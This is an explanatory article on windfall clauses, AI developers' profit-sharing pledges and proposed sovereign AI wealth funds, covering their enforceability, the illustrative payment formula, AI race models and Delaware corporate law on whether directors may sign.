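# Windfall clauses, profit-sharing pledges and sovereign AI wealth funds

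## What are the schemes for sharing AI gains, and what makes a promise to share enforceable?

Windfall clauses, developer pledges and AI wealth funds are ways to share the money that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may earn with people who don't own the companies that build it. A windfall clause is a binding advance commitment by an AI firm to give away a rising share of its profits if they become extremely large relative to the world economy. A developer pledge is a promise, legally binding or not, by an AI company, its founders or its staff to share profits, equity or personal wealth. An AI wealth fund is a proposed sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund held for public purposes) that would own shares in AI companies or draw its income from AI revenue. Under all three, whoever owes the money may be very powerful by the time it is due, so much depends on whether anyone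 could then make them pay.

The case for all of them starts from a forecast that AI profits will be concentrated in few hands. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) expected automation to move company income from wages to owners. They also thought the AI industry might be a natural oligopoly, because serving one more customer costs little and because firms with many kinds of data benefit when a system can apply what it learns from one task to another. Share ownership is already concentrated. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) cite US figures for the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything): 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The capacity to work is spread more evenly, because each person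 has one brain. The forecast is uncertain, and O'Keefe and colleagues allowed that if AI skills transfer poorly between fields, the result could be many separate monopolies with no global giant.

### Three families of scheme

A windfall clause is a contract between a firm (the signatory) and a distributor, which receives the firm's payments and passes them on. The firm owes little or nothing until its yearly profits pass a set fraction of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Developer pledges vary far more. O'Keefe and colleagues point to two forerunners from private philanthropy: the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires make a legally non-binding promise to give away more than half their wealth, and the Founders Pledge, which binds technology entrepreneurs to give a percentage of the proceeds when they sell their shares. A US Senate bill,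 the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would create an AI wealth fund and make large AI companies hand over half their equity in a one-time tax.

| Scheme | Who owes | What they owe | When it falls due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause | The signatory | Cash, as a share of the year's profits; shares in some variants | After a year in which profits pass a set fraction of GWP | The distributor, for onward giving |
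| Developer pledge | A company, its founders or its staff | Profits, shares or personal wealth | Whenever the promisor specified, such as on a sale of shares; sometimes no date at all | Usually a charity or foundation of the promisor's choosing |
| AI wealth fund: paying in | AI companies, as a gift or a tax | Shares, or revenue | On the date of the gift, or when the tax takes effect (90 days after enactment in the Senate bill) | The state's fund |
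| AI wealth fund: paying out | The state | Cash or public services | Usually every year | Residents or citizens |

The AI wealth fund takes up two rows because it contains two promises, a company's promise to deliver shares and the government's promise to pay residents. Once the company has delivered its shares, it has met its obligation, and whether residents are paid depends on the government.

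The windfall clause is the oldest of the AI proposals here. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *Windfall Clause*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford University, developed the idea in a 2020 report by O'Keefe and colleagues. The report had close ties to a firm the clause would bind, since OpenAI was among its funders and the lead author already had an OpenAI e-mail address. The report also considered a sovereign AI fund, but cautioned that buying large stakes would cost too much and that taking them by law would meet fierce opposition as expropriation.

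Six years later, the fund entered national politics. On 6 April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a paper it offered only as a starting point for discussion, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). On 5 June, President Trump spoke in favour of a public "partnership" in the AI companies. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, compared his remark with the plans of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders, who introduced the Senate bill on 18 June. Roll Call, in *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), judged the bill unlikely to become law under Republican control of Congress but found support for the general idea in both parties and inside the industry. Two weeks later, press reports said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating a gift to the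 US government of 5% of the equity of each leading AI company. Moon (2026) summarised these reports in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish sharing AI profits from sharing AI governance, meaning a say in how companies build, use and release the technology. The two need to be judged separately, because a scheme can pay people every year without giving them any influence over the company. O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that their clause would share income without control, and would make any shares it paid out non-voting. The Senate bill aims to share both. Its fund would hold voting shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, describes a commission that would use the votes to block company decisions it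 considers harmful. Companies have more at stake when a scheme seeks control, and O'Keefe and colleagues expected directors to fight any fund that tried to buy a significant voting share.

### The commitment problem

A promise to share extreme profits costs a firm little when it makes the promise, because those profits will probably never come, but if they do, the firm could owe more than it has under any other agreement.

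O’Keefe and colleagues supply the numbers for an example, all in 2010 dollars. Suppose that in 2019 a firm had a 1% chance of reaching profits of $5 trillion a year by 2060, and otherwise no chance of a windfall. Under their illustrative payment formula it would then owe about $488 billion a year, which they assume continues for ever. Discounted at 10% a year, that whole stream of payments weighs $64.9 billion in 2019. Multiply by the 1% chance and the promise costs the firm $649 million. That is roughly what Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away in a year and a half. (The report discounts by multiplying by 0.9 for each year. The more usual division by 1.1 gives about $1.08 billion, and the argument survives either way.)

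If the windfall has arrived by 2060, its probability has risen from 1% to 100%, and the payments no longer need to be discounted over decades. By the report's own method, the remaining payments are then worth about $4.9 trillion, some 7,500 times the cost of signing. Spending a billion dollars a year on lawyers and lobbyists to escape the pledge would be a modest investment by comparison. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that suits a party best today stops suiting it when the time comes to act, and everyone who can foresee this has reason to doubt the plan from the start.

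The timing of the benefits further weakens a firm's incentive to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues recommend the clause to firms partly because rewards such as easier hiring and a friendlier public begin at signing, while the costs come much later. That is a fair reason to sign, but by the time payment is due, the firm has already enjoyed decades of those rewards. It would still have some reasons to pay, since a default could anger its staff or provoke a government into seizing its assets. Some firms also keep voluntary promises. Google announced in 2004 that it would put about 1% of its equity and profits towards its foundation, and followed through in 2005. But giving up about 1% of a young company is much easier than paying $488 billion a year.

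The standard answer is a commitment device, an arrangement by which a party gives up some of its later options so that others can believe its promise now. Such a device has to be in place early. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a firm with a clear prospect of windfall profits would find the clause more expensive and become less likely to sign. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly concludes that, for an AI system that may one day outthink whoever enforces its bargain with people, a commitment device is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage. The comparison with companies is only an analogy, but in both cases a commitment is harder to secure later. Whether a promise signed early still holds decades later depends on what can enforce it.

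### A four-part test

A promise is enforceable when someone other than the promisor has the right to demand payment and the practical means to obtain it against the promisor's will. It is dependent on goodwill when the promisor can drop it, rewrite it or outlast it without anyone making them pay. Four questions sort one from the other:

1. Is there an identifiable party with the right to claim?
2. Is there a court or other body able to order payment?
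3. Are there assets within its reach?
4. Can the promisor change the rule alone?

A promise is enforceable only if the answer to each of the first three questions is yes and the answer to the last is no.

Promises to benefit "humanity" tend to fail because humanity cannot sue to enforce them. In 1946 the mining company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which had made a fortune from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare in the colony. O'Keefe and colleagues recount that the governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits. The people the money would have helped had no claim to it. A windfall clause addresses this problem by naming the organisation that will distribute the money as the firm's counterparty. Someone still has to watch the distributor, because in the United States usually only a state's attorney general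 can sue the managers of a charity for misusing its funds. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest, following the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, that the charity's charter give a third party the right to sue.

A claimant also needs a court or agency that can enforce the claim. China's Company Law tells companies to "bear social responsibilities", but the provision is aspirational, and no court will order a company to pay a specific sum under it. A contract gives a court definite terms to enforce. A tax goes further because the state can assess the debt itself and add penalties, as the Senate bill would for companies that underpay.

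A court can enforce an order to pay only against property it can reach. The bill contains rules against companies that move their legal home abroad to escape the tax while keeping the same managers or most of the same shareholders. Shares that a fund already holds are safer in this respect than cash due in 2060, because the fund doesn't have to collect them.

When a promise is new and everyone means it, it is easy to overlook who has the power to change it. A company's board can withdraw a policy it adopted, but it cannot change a contract without the other party's agreement. O'Keefe and colleagues would let a signatory ask for release from the clause if a government introduced a suitable tax, but an independent body would decide. States are harder to bind, since a legislature can usually amend the law under which it pays. Any AI wealth fund would face this problem when paying out money,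 and the oil funds of Norway and Alaska, which Sanders's office cites as precedents, have faced it too.

### Three degrees of dominance

The answers to the four questions can change as the debtor grows. "Dominant" covers at least three situations, and people often conflate them when arguing about AI profits. A firm may lead its market and still obey the courts like any other company. It may be strong enough to shape the laws and outlast litigation, so that courts still rule on its cases but their rulings seldom hurt it. Or it may be beyond the reach of any court or government.

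Even a well-drafted windfall clause becomes harder to enforce as the firm bound by it grows more powerful. If the firm merely leads its market, the distributor sues, wins and collects. If the firm can shape the laws, the distributor still has its contract, but the firm can drag out the case, look for loopholes or pressure lawmakers and judges. O'Keefe and colleagues foresaw these tactics and proposed that the firm pay the distributor's legal fees, give it an ownership stake, and share any AI system that conferred an advantage in court. Those terms would help a distributor that risked being outspent or outargued, but they would do much less if the legislature changed the law governing the contract. If the firm is beyond the reach of every court, the clause fails on the second and third questions however well it is written, and O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the survival of the rule of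 law is a problem far larger than the clause.

The windfall clause is especially vulnerable to a company refusing to pay, because large payments fall due only after the company has become very powerful. In the illustrative version, heavy payments start once profits pass 1% of gross world product (GWP). Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06% that year. A firm that owed serious money would therefore have profits more than sixteen times Apple's as a share of the world economy, and O'Keefe and colleagues describe such a firm as one of the most powerful agents in the world. A scheme that collects shares early does so while the company still answers to courts, although somebody must still protect the shares afterwards.

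States can be dominant in the same three ways. A government may lose a case over its citizens' dividend and pay what it owes. It may have the votes to repeal the dividend before the case comes to trial. Or it may answer to no court, in which case residents will receive what it chooses to give them.

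## How does the windfall clause work, and why would a firm sign it?

A windfall clause uses a formula, called the windfall function, to calculate how much a signatory owes from its profit for the year. O'Keefe and colleagues sketched one as a proof of concept and expected a final version to differ. It works like income tax bands. The firm pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product (GWP), 1% on the slice between 0.1% and 1% of GWP, 20% on the slice between 1% and 10%, and 50% on everything above 10%. Profit means the pre-tax income of the firm and its subsidiaries.

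The $488 billion bill for a firm with profits of $5 trillion comes from applying these bands to the OECD's forecast of $268 trillion for GWP in 2060 (all in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit. It owes 1% of the next $2.412 trillion, or $24.12 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total is $488.12 billion, a little under 10% of the year's profit. Almost all of it comes from the 20% band, so the point at which that band starts affects the total much more than the rate below it does.

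For any profit P between 1% and 10% of GWP (G), the calculation shortens to one line:

owed = 0.00009 × G + 0.2 × (P − 0.01 × G)

A firm with profits equal to 2% of gross world product would owe about 10% of those profits, and a firm with profits equal to 10% of gross world product would owe about 18%.

### Who would owe money now

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* estimates that GWP at market exchange rates in 2025 was $118.2 trillion, a figure that can be used to convert the bands to today's dollars.

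| Profit as a share of GWP | Rate on this slice | The slice in 2025 dollars | Total owed at the top of the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $118.2 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $118.2 billion to $1.18 trillion | $10.6 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion | $2.14 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $11.8 trillion | No upper limit |

In 2018 no technology firm came close to owing anything under the clause. O'Keefe and colleagues put Apple's profits at 0.06% of GWP, below the 0.1% threshold, though the figures they used ($59.5 billion in profit and $85.8 trillion in GWP) give about 0.07%. The only company they found above the threshold was the oil producer Saudi Aramco.

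Alphabet, Google's parent, has since passed the $118.2 billion threshold. It made $132.2 billion after tax in 2025, as Verdict reported, and its pre-tax profit must have been higher. Its operating income, which excludes gains on investments, was also above the threshold, at $129.0 billion. If the clause applied to the after-tax figure, Alphabet would owe 1% of the roughly $14 billion above the threshold, or $140 million. If Alphabet paid tax at the full US federal rate of 21%, its pre-tax profit was about $167 billion and it would owe roughly $490 million. Either sum is well under half a per cent of its profits. Several of the largest technology firms earn profits of that order, and any whose pre-tax profit exceeds the threshold would owe on the same terms. None is near the 20% band. Alphabet's after-tax profit would have to grow about ninefold to reach it.

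OpenAI would owe nothing under the clause because it loses money, and payments depend on profit, regardless of how many people use a company's products, how capable its models are or how highly investors value it. This is a serious gap in a scheme meant for very powerful firms. A company that spends all its revenue on computing power and research could lead the world in AI for years without reporting a profit or owing anything.

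### What the formula is meant to achieve

O'Keefe and colleagues set six aims for any windfall function, including transparency, which means that outsiders should be able to check the bill easily. Tax-style bands help because anyone with a company's accounts and a figure for GWP can calculate the payment. But the contract must specify which GWP figure to use. The IMF also values world output at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower prices in poorer countries, and on that basis GWP in 2025 was $210.3 trillion. The first threshold would then be $210 billion, and Alphabet would owe nothing. O'Keefe and colleagues propose naming a body such as the World Bank to supply the figure, which solves the problem if the contract also names the measure.

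The clause's profit thresholds also move with gross world product, because a profit of $1 trillion would be astonishing today but might be ordinary in a much richer world. But this also means that a general boom would raise the thresholds. If AI doubled world output and one firm's profits doubled with it, the firm would stay in the same band.

They also call for adequacy, meaning that payments should match the size of the problem. The $488 billion in their example exceeds the $428 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2018. But even sums like this are small when shared among the whole world. A firm with profits of 2% of GWP in 2025 would have owed about $247 billion, or around $30 for each of the world's eight billion people. That would do a great deal of good if it went to the poorest, but it would not replace anybody's wages.

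The 1% band exists for a different reason, which O'Keefe and colleagues call pre-windfall commitment. They want signatories to make small payments well before large ones are due, so that both the firm and the distributor get used to the process. A record of payment would also make it harder for the firm to argue later that it never meant to be bound. The rate is about what a typical Fortune 500 company already gives away. On the 2025 figures, Alphabet would already owe these small payments if it had signed.

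Incentive alignment means that a signatory should always be better off earning more. The bands achieve this because each rate applies only to the profit within its band. If the 20% rate applied to a firm's whole profit once it passed 1% of GWP, its bill in 2025 would have jumped at that point from $10.6 billion to $236 billion, and the firm would have had a strong reason to keep its profit just below the threshold, perhaps by making investments it didn't need. With bands, a firm just above the threshold keeps 80 cents of each extra dollar.

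That holds only if tax stays moderate. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, pointed out that the clause counts profit before tax, while US law usually limits a company's deduction for donations to 10% of its taxable income. A government might respond to enormous AI profits by raising corporate tax steeply, and the formula allows the tax and the clause together to exceed 100%. In the top band, a firm taxed at more than 50% with no deduction would lose money on each further dollar of profit. Larks, who posts under a pseudonym on the EA Forum, offered this as a curiosity, and it is easily fixed by defining profit as income after tax.

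The last aim is competitiveness: the duty should not cause signatories to lose the market to firms that never signed. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a company earning more than 1% of GWP is by definition beating its competitors and can afford something like a second corporate tax. They defend the 50% rate by noting that, at a 20% profit margin, a firm with profits of 10% of GWP would have revenue equal to half the world's output, and so little competition to worry about. This argument is fair for a firm that already dominates its market, but the prospect of paying might handicap a firm before it gets there, which is the basis of the investors' objection below.

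### Other ways to set the duty

The simplest changes are to the thresholds and rates. O'Keefe and colleagues also consider a rate that climbs smoothly, which would remove the jump from 1% to 20% but be harder for outsiders to follow. Another option is to ask less of firms that seem more likely to succeed, because the same promise costs them more. That might persuade the companies that matter most to sign, but the clause would collect less from them.

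A bigger change would be to base the duty on market capitalisation, the total value of a company's shares. O'Keefe and colleagues thought this especially promising, because managers cannot easily push their share price down without angering shareholders. The duty would also apply to a leading company that makes a loss. But the brackets would have to change. A company worth $3 trillion is valued at about 2.5% of GWP, and at the existing rates it would owe $374 billion a year, far more than any firm now earns. A company with no profit would have to borrow or sell shares to pay.

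The firm could avoid that difficulty by paying in shares, which requires no cash. Suppose it has 1 billion shares and must issue 250 million new ones to the distributor once its profits or market value pass a set level. The distributor then owns 20% of the company, and the existing owners' combined stake falls from 100% to 80%, a reduction called dilution. The distributor receives income from its shares only when the company pays dividends, which is unlikely while the company is losing money, although the distributor could sell some of the shares.

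O'Keefe and colleagues suggest using contingent convertible bonds, which are debts that turn into shares if a stated event occurs. The firm would grant the bonds to a nonprofit, which could convert them only if the firm achieved windfall profits. The nonprofit would hold a financial instrument from the start, whereas under the cash version it holds a promise of future donations.

A cap on returns instead limits the total dividends each share can earn, and any further profit that would have gone to its owner goes to the public purpose. OpenAI adopted such a cap, which limited its first investors to one hundred times what they put in. The cap is meant to limit the concentration of wealth among a few lucky shareholders, which a levy on the company affects only indirectly. One drawback is that some shareholders eventually reach the cap and can't receive any more dividends.

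### What signing costs

The whole appeal to firms is that signing is cheap. For a firm with a 1% chance of a windfall 41 years away, the cost was $649 million by the report's arithmetic, or $1.08 billion by the usual method of discounting. By the usual method, the price of signing is:

price = chance of windfall × yearly payment × 11 ÷ 1.1^(years until it starts)

The 11 is there because, at a 10% discount rate, an endless stream of $1 a year beginning today is worth $11.

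O'Keefe and colleagues took their date, 2061, from a survey of AI researchers. It was the median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every economically relevant task. They called the 1% chance optimistic. Both figures are uncertain, and the price is very sensitive to them. The following prices all assume a payment of $488 billion in 2010 dollars.

| Years until the windfall | 1% chance | 10% chance | 50% chance |
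|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | $1.1 billion | $10.8 billion | $54 billion |
| 20 | $8.0 billion | $80 billion | $399 billion |
| 10 | $20.7 billion | $207 billion | $1.04 trillion |
| 5 | $33 billion | $333 billion | $1.67 trillion |

For a firm that gives itself a 10% chance of a windfall in ten years, the expected cost of signing would be about $207 billion in 2010 dollars, well over Alphabet's entire 2025 profit even before adjusting for inflation. No board could present that as routine corporate giving, and the argument that directors may lawfully sign depends on the expected cost being low. Delay alone also raises the cost. A firm that signed in 2026 with the same 1% chance of a windfall in 2060 would face an expected cost of $2.1 billion, nearly double the 2019 figure.

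The clause looks less expensive when the payment is measured as a share of the windfall profit, which in the example is always about 9.8%. In the bottom right-hand corner of the table, the firm gives up $1.67 trillion, but the stream of profits it expects is worth about $17 trillion. The cost in dollars rises because the expected profit does. How much this matters to a firm depends on how much of its value comes from the chance of a windfall. For a large company with other income, a 1% chance of a windfall is a small part of its value, so the clause costs very little by comparison. For a young AI company whose investors are paying mostly for the chance of a windfall, the clause is always expensive, because it takes nearly a tenth of what they are buying.

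O'Keefe and colleagues observe that a firm should be less willing to sign the more likely it is to earn windfall profits in the near future, because its managers owe a duty to shareholders. They make this point to reassure politicians that a firm that signs isn't claiming it will soon earn such profits. But it also implies that the first firms to sign will tend to be those least likely ever to owe anything.

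A windfall clause can cost a firm almost nothing in present value and still be worth a lot to the public, partly because of discounting. Shareholders compare the clause with other investments, so they value a payment due in 41 years at about a fiftieth of its size. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the public should not discount the harm of entrenched wealth and power in this way, because the harm is no less bad for arriving later. They add that some benefits, such as calmer politics and an example for other firms, could come even if no windfall ever did. The argument about discounting is the more convincing of the two, but it holds only if the firm pays when the time comes.

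### Why sign anyway

O'Keefe and colleagues give three main reasons for a firm to sign, of which hiring offers the most immediate benefit. Good AI researchers are scarce and expensive, and some care what their employer does. They cite a study by Karine Nyborg and Tao Zhang in which firms with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than firms with a poor one. If even a fraction of that difference carried over to AI laboratories, the savings could cover the cost of a promise that is unlikely to come due.

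That condition is doubtful. The figure is a correlation across ordinary firms and may partly reflect differences in the jobs they offer. The protests at Google and Microsoft that O'Keefe and colleagues cite were about how the companies' technology was used, chiefly by the military and immigration authorities, so they are weak evidence of how staff feel about profits. AI researchers also tend to hold shares in their employer, and a windfall clause would reduce their gains if the firm did extremely well. It could therefore put off some of the people it is supposed to attract.

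The second motive is public goodwill. O'Keefe and colleagues cite research that finds a positive link between social responsibility and financial results, and they suggest that reputation and profit reinforce each other. This evidence also concerns modest programmes that customers can see, such as certified timber or fair-trade food. No one knows whether a contingent promise about the distant future would influence customers in the same way.

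The strongest of the three is protection from governments. If one company's profits passed 1% of world output while many people were losing their jobs, governments would be unlikely to leave it alone. The realistic alternative to the clause might be a special tax or outright expropriation, and 10% of profits looks like a bargain by comparison. O'Keefe and colleagues add that a foreign government would have less reason to seize the local assets of a company that had promised its citizens a share, and that a government that seized the whole company would anger every other country expecting money from it.

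But a private contract cannot stop a state from taxing. A signatory might have to pay both the tax and what it owes under the clause, at least until it was released from the clause, so signing gains it some political sympathy but no legal protection. Signing might even invite trouble, because it suggests to the public that the firm expects to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that politicians who reached that conclusion could make signatories the first targets for nationalisation. On balance, the political motive still looks sound for a firm that fears a backlash, but it is much weaker for one that expects to be able to shape the laws.

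### A race with a shared prize

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds safety to these motives. If every competitor knows that the winner will share its profits, each has less to fear from losing and so less reason to cut corners on safety to win. On this view, a firm might sign to make the race less likely to end in a disaster that destroys it.

One analysis of the windfall clause builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In the model, several firms compete to build transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change most of life and society irreversibly. Each firm has a capability, which measures how fast it could go with no precautions, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest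 score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that the world avoids a disaster. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a firm, and a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. A rival's safe victory is worth 1 minus a number called enmity, which runs from 0 (the firm doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two firms know each other's strength, the leader is 0.2 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses safety level s, the rival can overtake by choosing a level just below s − 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − 0.2. If the rival stays behind, it expects 0.5 × s. Overtaking is better for the rival whenever s is above 0.4, so the leader chooses 0.4, the highest safety level that keeps it ahead. The chance of disaster is then 60%, and the leader's expected payoff is 0.4. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by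 enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

In the same example, a windfall clause could require the winner to donate half the prize to causes that both firms value at 0.8 per unit given (a "donation enmity" of 0.2, in the paper's terms). Winning safely is now worth 0.9, because the firm keeps half and values the donated half at 0.8. Losing safely is worth 0.65, up from 0.5, because the loser also values the donated half at 0.8. The smaller gap between winning and losing makes the rival less inclined to gamble, so the leader can raise its safety to 0.72. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 28%. Both firms gain despite the donation, with the leader's expected payoff rising from 0.4 to about 0.65 and the rival's from 0.2 to about 0.47.

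Bova and colleagues find that this holds under a wide range of conditions. Their standard case has two firms, enmity of 0.5, and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. Without a clause, they calculate a 23% chance of disaster. If the firms agree to the clause before they know who is ahead, both expect to gain even from pledging the entire prize, as long as donation enmity is no higher than about 0.4. Pledging everything removes the reason to race, which in the model makes development completely safe.

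The clause becomes more attractive as the race becomes more dangerous. With five firms instead of two, the same formula gives a 45% chance of disaster, and the firms would accept a full pledge with donation enmity as high as 0.67. They would sign even though they would rather a rival kept the money than have it go to those causes, because racing without the pledge is so dangerous.

The model depends on many assumptions. The first is that the clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed. Under this arrangement, known as an assurance contract, no firm risks binding itself alone, but one refusal defeats the whole scheme. The model also assumes that one winner takes everything, that nobody can earn a windfall without risking disaster, and that a disaster is equally bad for all. Finally, it assumes that firms understand the danger and agree about its size, which is a strong assumption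 because industry leaders disagree in public about how risky AI is.

Bova and colleagues ask whether firms would want to leave an early clause once they learned who was ahead, and conclude that they rarely would. But in their model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as enmity can be completely safe and still win, so the clause costs it money and gives it nothing it didn't already have. Unless it values the donations as highly as its own profits, it would prefer to have no clause. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a leader is no better off with the clause, but they don't highlight that the leader is that far ahead 56% of the time in their standard case.

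So the model supports signing early, while the race is open, and it explains why close rivals might keep a clause in force. It gives no reason for a firm far ahead of its rivals to remain bound by one. It also doesn't cover the period after the race, because it assumes that the winner pays. Bova and colleagues recognise that a firm with windfall profits might gain the power to disrupt legal proceedings, but they leave that problem to whoever designs the contract.

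### Who gets to spend the money

The model also assumes that winners and losers value the donations equally. Larks disputes this assumption, though without using the model. In an ordinary company, the chief executive controls very little of the profit. A founder might own 10% of the shares and a hired manager much less, while the rest belongs to outside investors, many of them pension and index funds. If a windfall clause diverts half the profits to good causes and management picks the causes, the founder's share to spend freely falls from 10% of the profits to 5%, but the founder also directs the 50% that goes to philanthropy. The founder can't spend that money on personal luxuries but can use it to advance political projects, which many very rich people care about more.

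Larks expects the clause to speed up the race because it makes winning more valuable to the people who decide how hard to race, and losing worse. Today the head of a losing company probably owns some of the winner's shares through a diversified portfolio. Under the clause, part of the return on those shares would go to a fund controlled by a competitor whose politics the loser may detest.

In the two-firm example, the same clause can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on who spends the money. Suppose the lead is still 0.2, enmity is 0.5 and the pledge is half the prize, but the winner chooses the causes and values the donated half as highly as its own profits. If the loser dislikes those causes and values that half at only 0.2, winning safely is worth 1 and losing safely is worth 0.35. The leader can then sustain a safety level of only about 0.31, and the chance of disaster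 is 69%, against 60% with no clause. If the loser instead values the donated half exactly as much as the winner's profits, the clause has no effect on safety.

Readers of Larks's post replied that O'Keefe and colleagues' proposals would pay the money into a trust outside the company's control, so the chief executive would not be the one handing it out. That is a good answer to the objection as first stated. Larks replied that the objection was to how the clause was likely to be implemented in practice, and that management would have a great deal of discretion over who ran any such trust. Oversight by the company's board would not help much either, because many technology companies have weak boards and founders with extra votes.

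O'Keefe and colleagues give this worry some support by suggesting that firms be given some say in how the windfall is spent, to encourage them to sign. The influence that makes signing more attractive also makes the race more dangerous. Larks proposes fixing the beneficiaries in advance, ideally with every firm naming the same ones. In the model, too, the race is safer because the losers also value how the money is spent. The objection therefore applies mainly to a carelessly drafted clause. A strict clause with an independent distributor largely avoids it, but is also the kind a founder has the least personal reason to sign.

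### Investors and the missing signatures

Investors' simpler complaint is that if two AI companies are equally promising and one has pledged to give away part of any windfall, new investors will prefer the other. The more responsible firm then raises less capital and loses out to a company that has made no pledge. O'Keefe and colleagues take this problem seriously, and say that a clause might not be worth pursuing if it could not avoid creating perverse incentives.

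The size of the handicap depends on the terms. Under the illustrative function, a firm whose profits equal 2% of GWP gives up about a tenth of them, and only in its most successful years. An investor who hopes for a hundredfold return might not mind getting ninetyfold, but AI companies compete to raise very large sums, and losing a tenth of the best outcome is a real disadvantage when all else is equal.

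O'Keefe and colleagues propose to solve this by paying the distributor in shares. The firm could then raise new money by issuing preferred shares, which have a claim on the profits ahead of the distributor's. New investors would lose nothing by backing a signatory. The cost would fall instead on holders of ordinary shares, including the founders, staff and earliest backers, who have to agree to the clause. Each new issue of preferred shares would also weaken the distributor's position, since more investors would be paid before it.

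The assurance contract in Bova and colleagues' model would remove the problem more cleanly. If the clause binds nobody until every serious competitor has signed, investors have no unbound rival to turn to. Getting every signature would be difficult, because the competitors may include companies in several countries and perhaps state laboratories with no shareholders and no profits to measure. Agreements among competitors can also draw antitrust scrutiny, although O'Keefe and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission has accepted that joint projects for social ends can do good without harming competition.

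None of this work names a firm that has signed a windfall clause. O'Keefe and colleagues listed none in 2020, and wrote in their shorter conference paper that they had introduced the clause to stimulate thought and debate. A year later, Bova and colleagues still treated it as a proposal. In the 2023 discussion of the race objection, Larks knew of no firm that had both signed a windfall clause or anything similar and set up a legally binding trust to carry it out.

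## Could a court make a dominant firm pay under a windfall clause?

No court has had to enforce a windfall clause, because no firm appears to have signed one. Predictions about how a court would treat one have to rely on cases about museums, mergers and executive pay. Most of these come from Delaware, where more large American companies are incorporated than in any other state. They suggest that a court would uphold the clause and order a firm to pay money it already owed. A firm that tried to get out of the clause before it had any windfall profits would have a much better chance of succeeding.

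### May directors sign?

Directors of a Delaware company must act in its interests, so a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars could be challenged as a breach of that duty. But under the business judgment rule, courts defer heavily to directors who make an informed decision and have nothing personal to gain from it, even when the benefit to the company is intangible or uncertain. Gifts must also be reasonable in size, and Delaware judges use the federal tax deduction for corporate donations, which is capped at 10% of taxable income, as a guide.

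In practice the limit seems loose. In *Sullivan v. Hammer*, the only Delaware case on the point, shareholders sued over Occidental Petroleum's agreement to support a museum named after its chairman, Armand Hammer. Construction alone would cost about $50 million, according to Casebriefs' *Sullivan v. Hammer*, and the museum would also get a rent-free 30-year lease. One side valued the gift at 7% of the company's net income and the other at 15% to 17%, and the court found it reasonable without deciding who was right. O'Keefe and colleagues add that no American court has struck down a corporate gift in any modern challenge. But the precedent is weak. As Holland (1991) explained in *Kahn v. Sullivan*, the appeal was about the approval of a settlement, so no court had to decide after a full trial whether the gift was lawful.

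A payment under the clause could be thousands of times larger than Occidental's gift, but O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, just as it would judge a grant of stock options. In 2005 Facebook, valued at $100 million earlier that year, granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options that eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion before tax. Although this was absurd pay in hindsight for running such a small company, it was probably reasonable at the time because nobody knew that Facebook would succeed.

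A later dispute shows a limit to the comparison. In 2018 Tesla granted Elon Musk options on 1% of its shares for each of twelve sets of targets, and it had met them all by early 2023 (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package*, 2025). Delaware's Court of Chancery cancelled the options in 2024. It considered Musk to be Tesla's controlling shareholder, so he had to prove that the deal was fair to the company, and he failed (O'Connell, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Tesla Compensation Package*, 2025). The state's Supreme Court restored the options in December 2025, but only because it thought cancellation was the wrong remedy. It did not decide whether the plan was fair (Gibson Dunn, *Delaware Reinstates Musk's Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award*, 2025).

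A founder who controlled both the signatory and its distributor might face the same burden of proof. O'Keefe and colleagues warn that directors would probably lose the court's deference if they gave company money to a charity that employed them, but apparently not if they only sat on its board.

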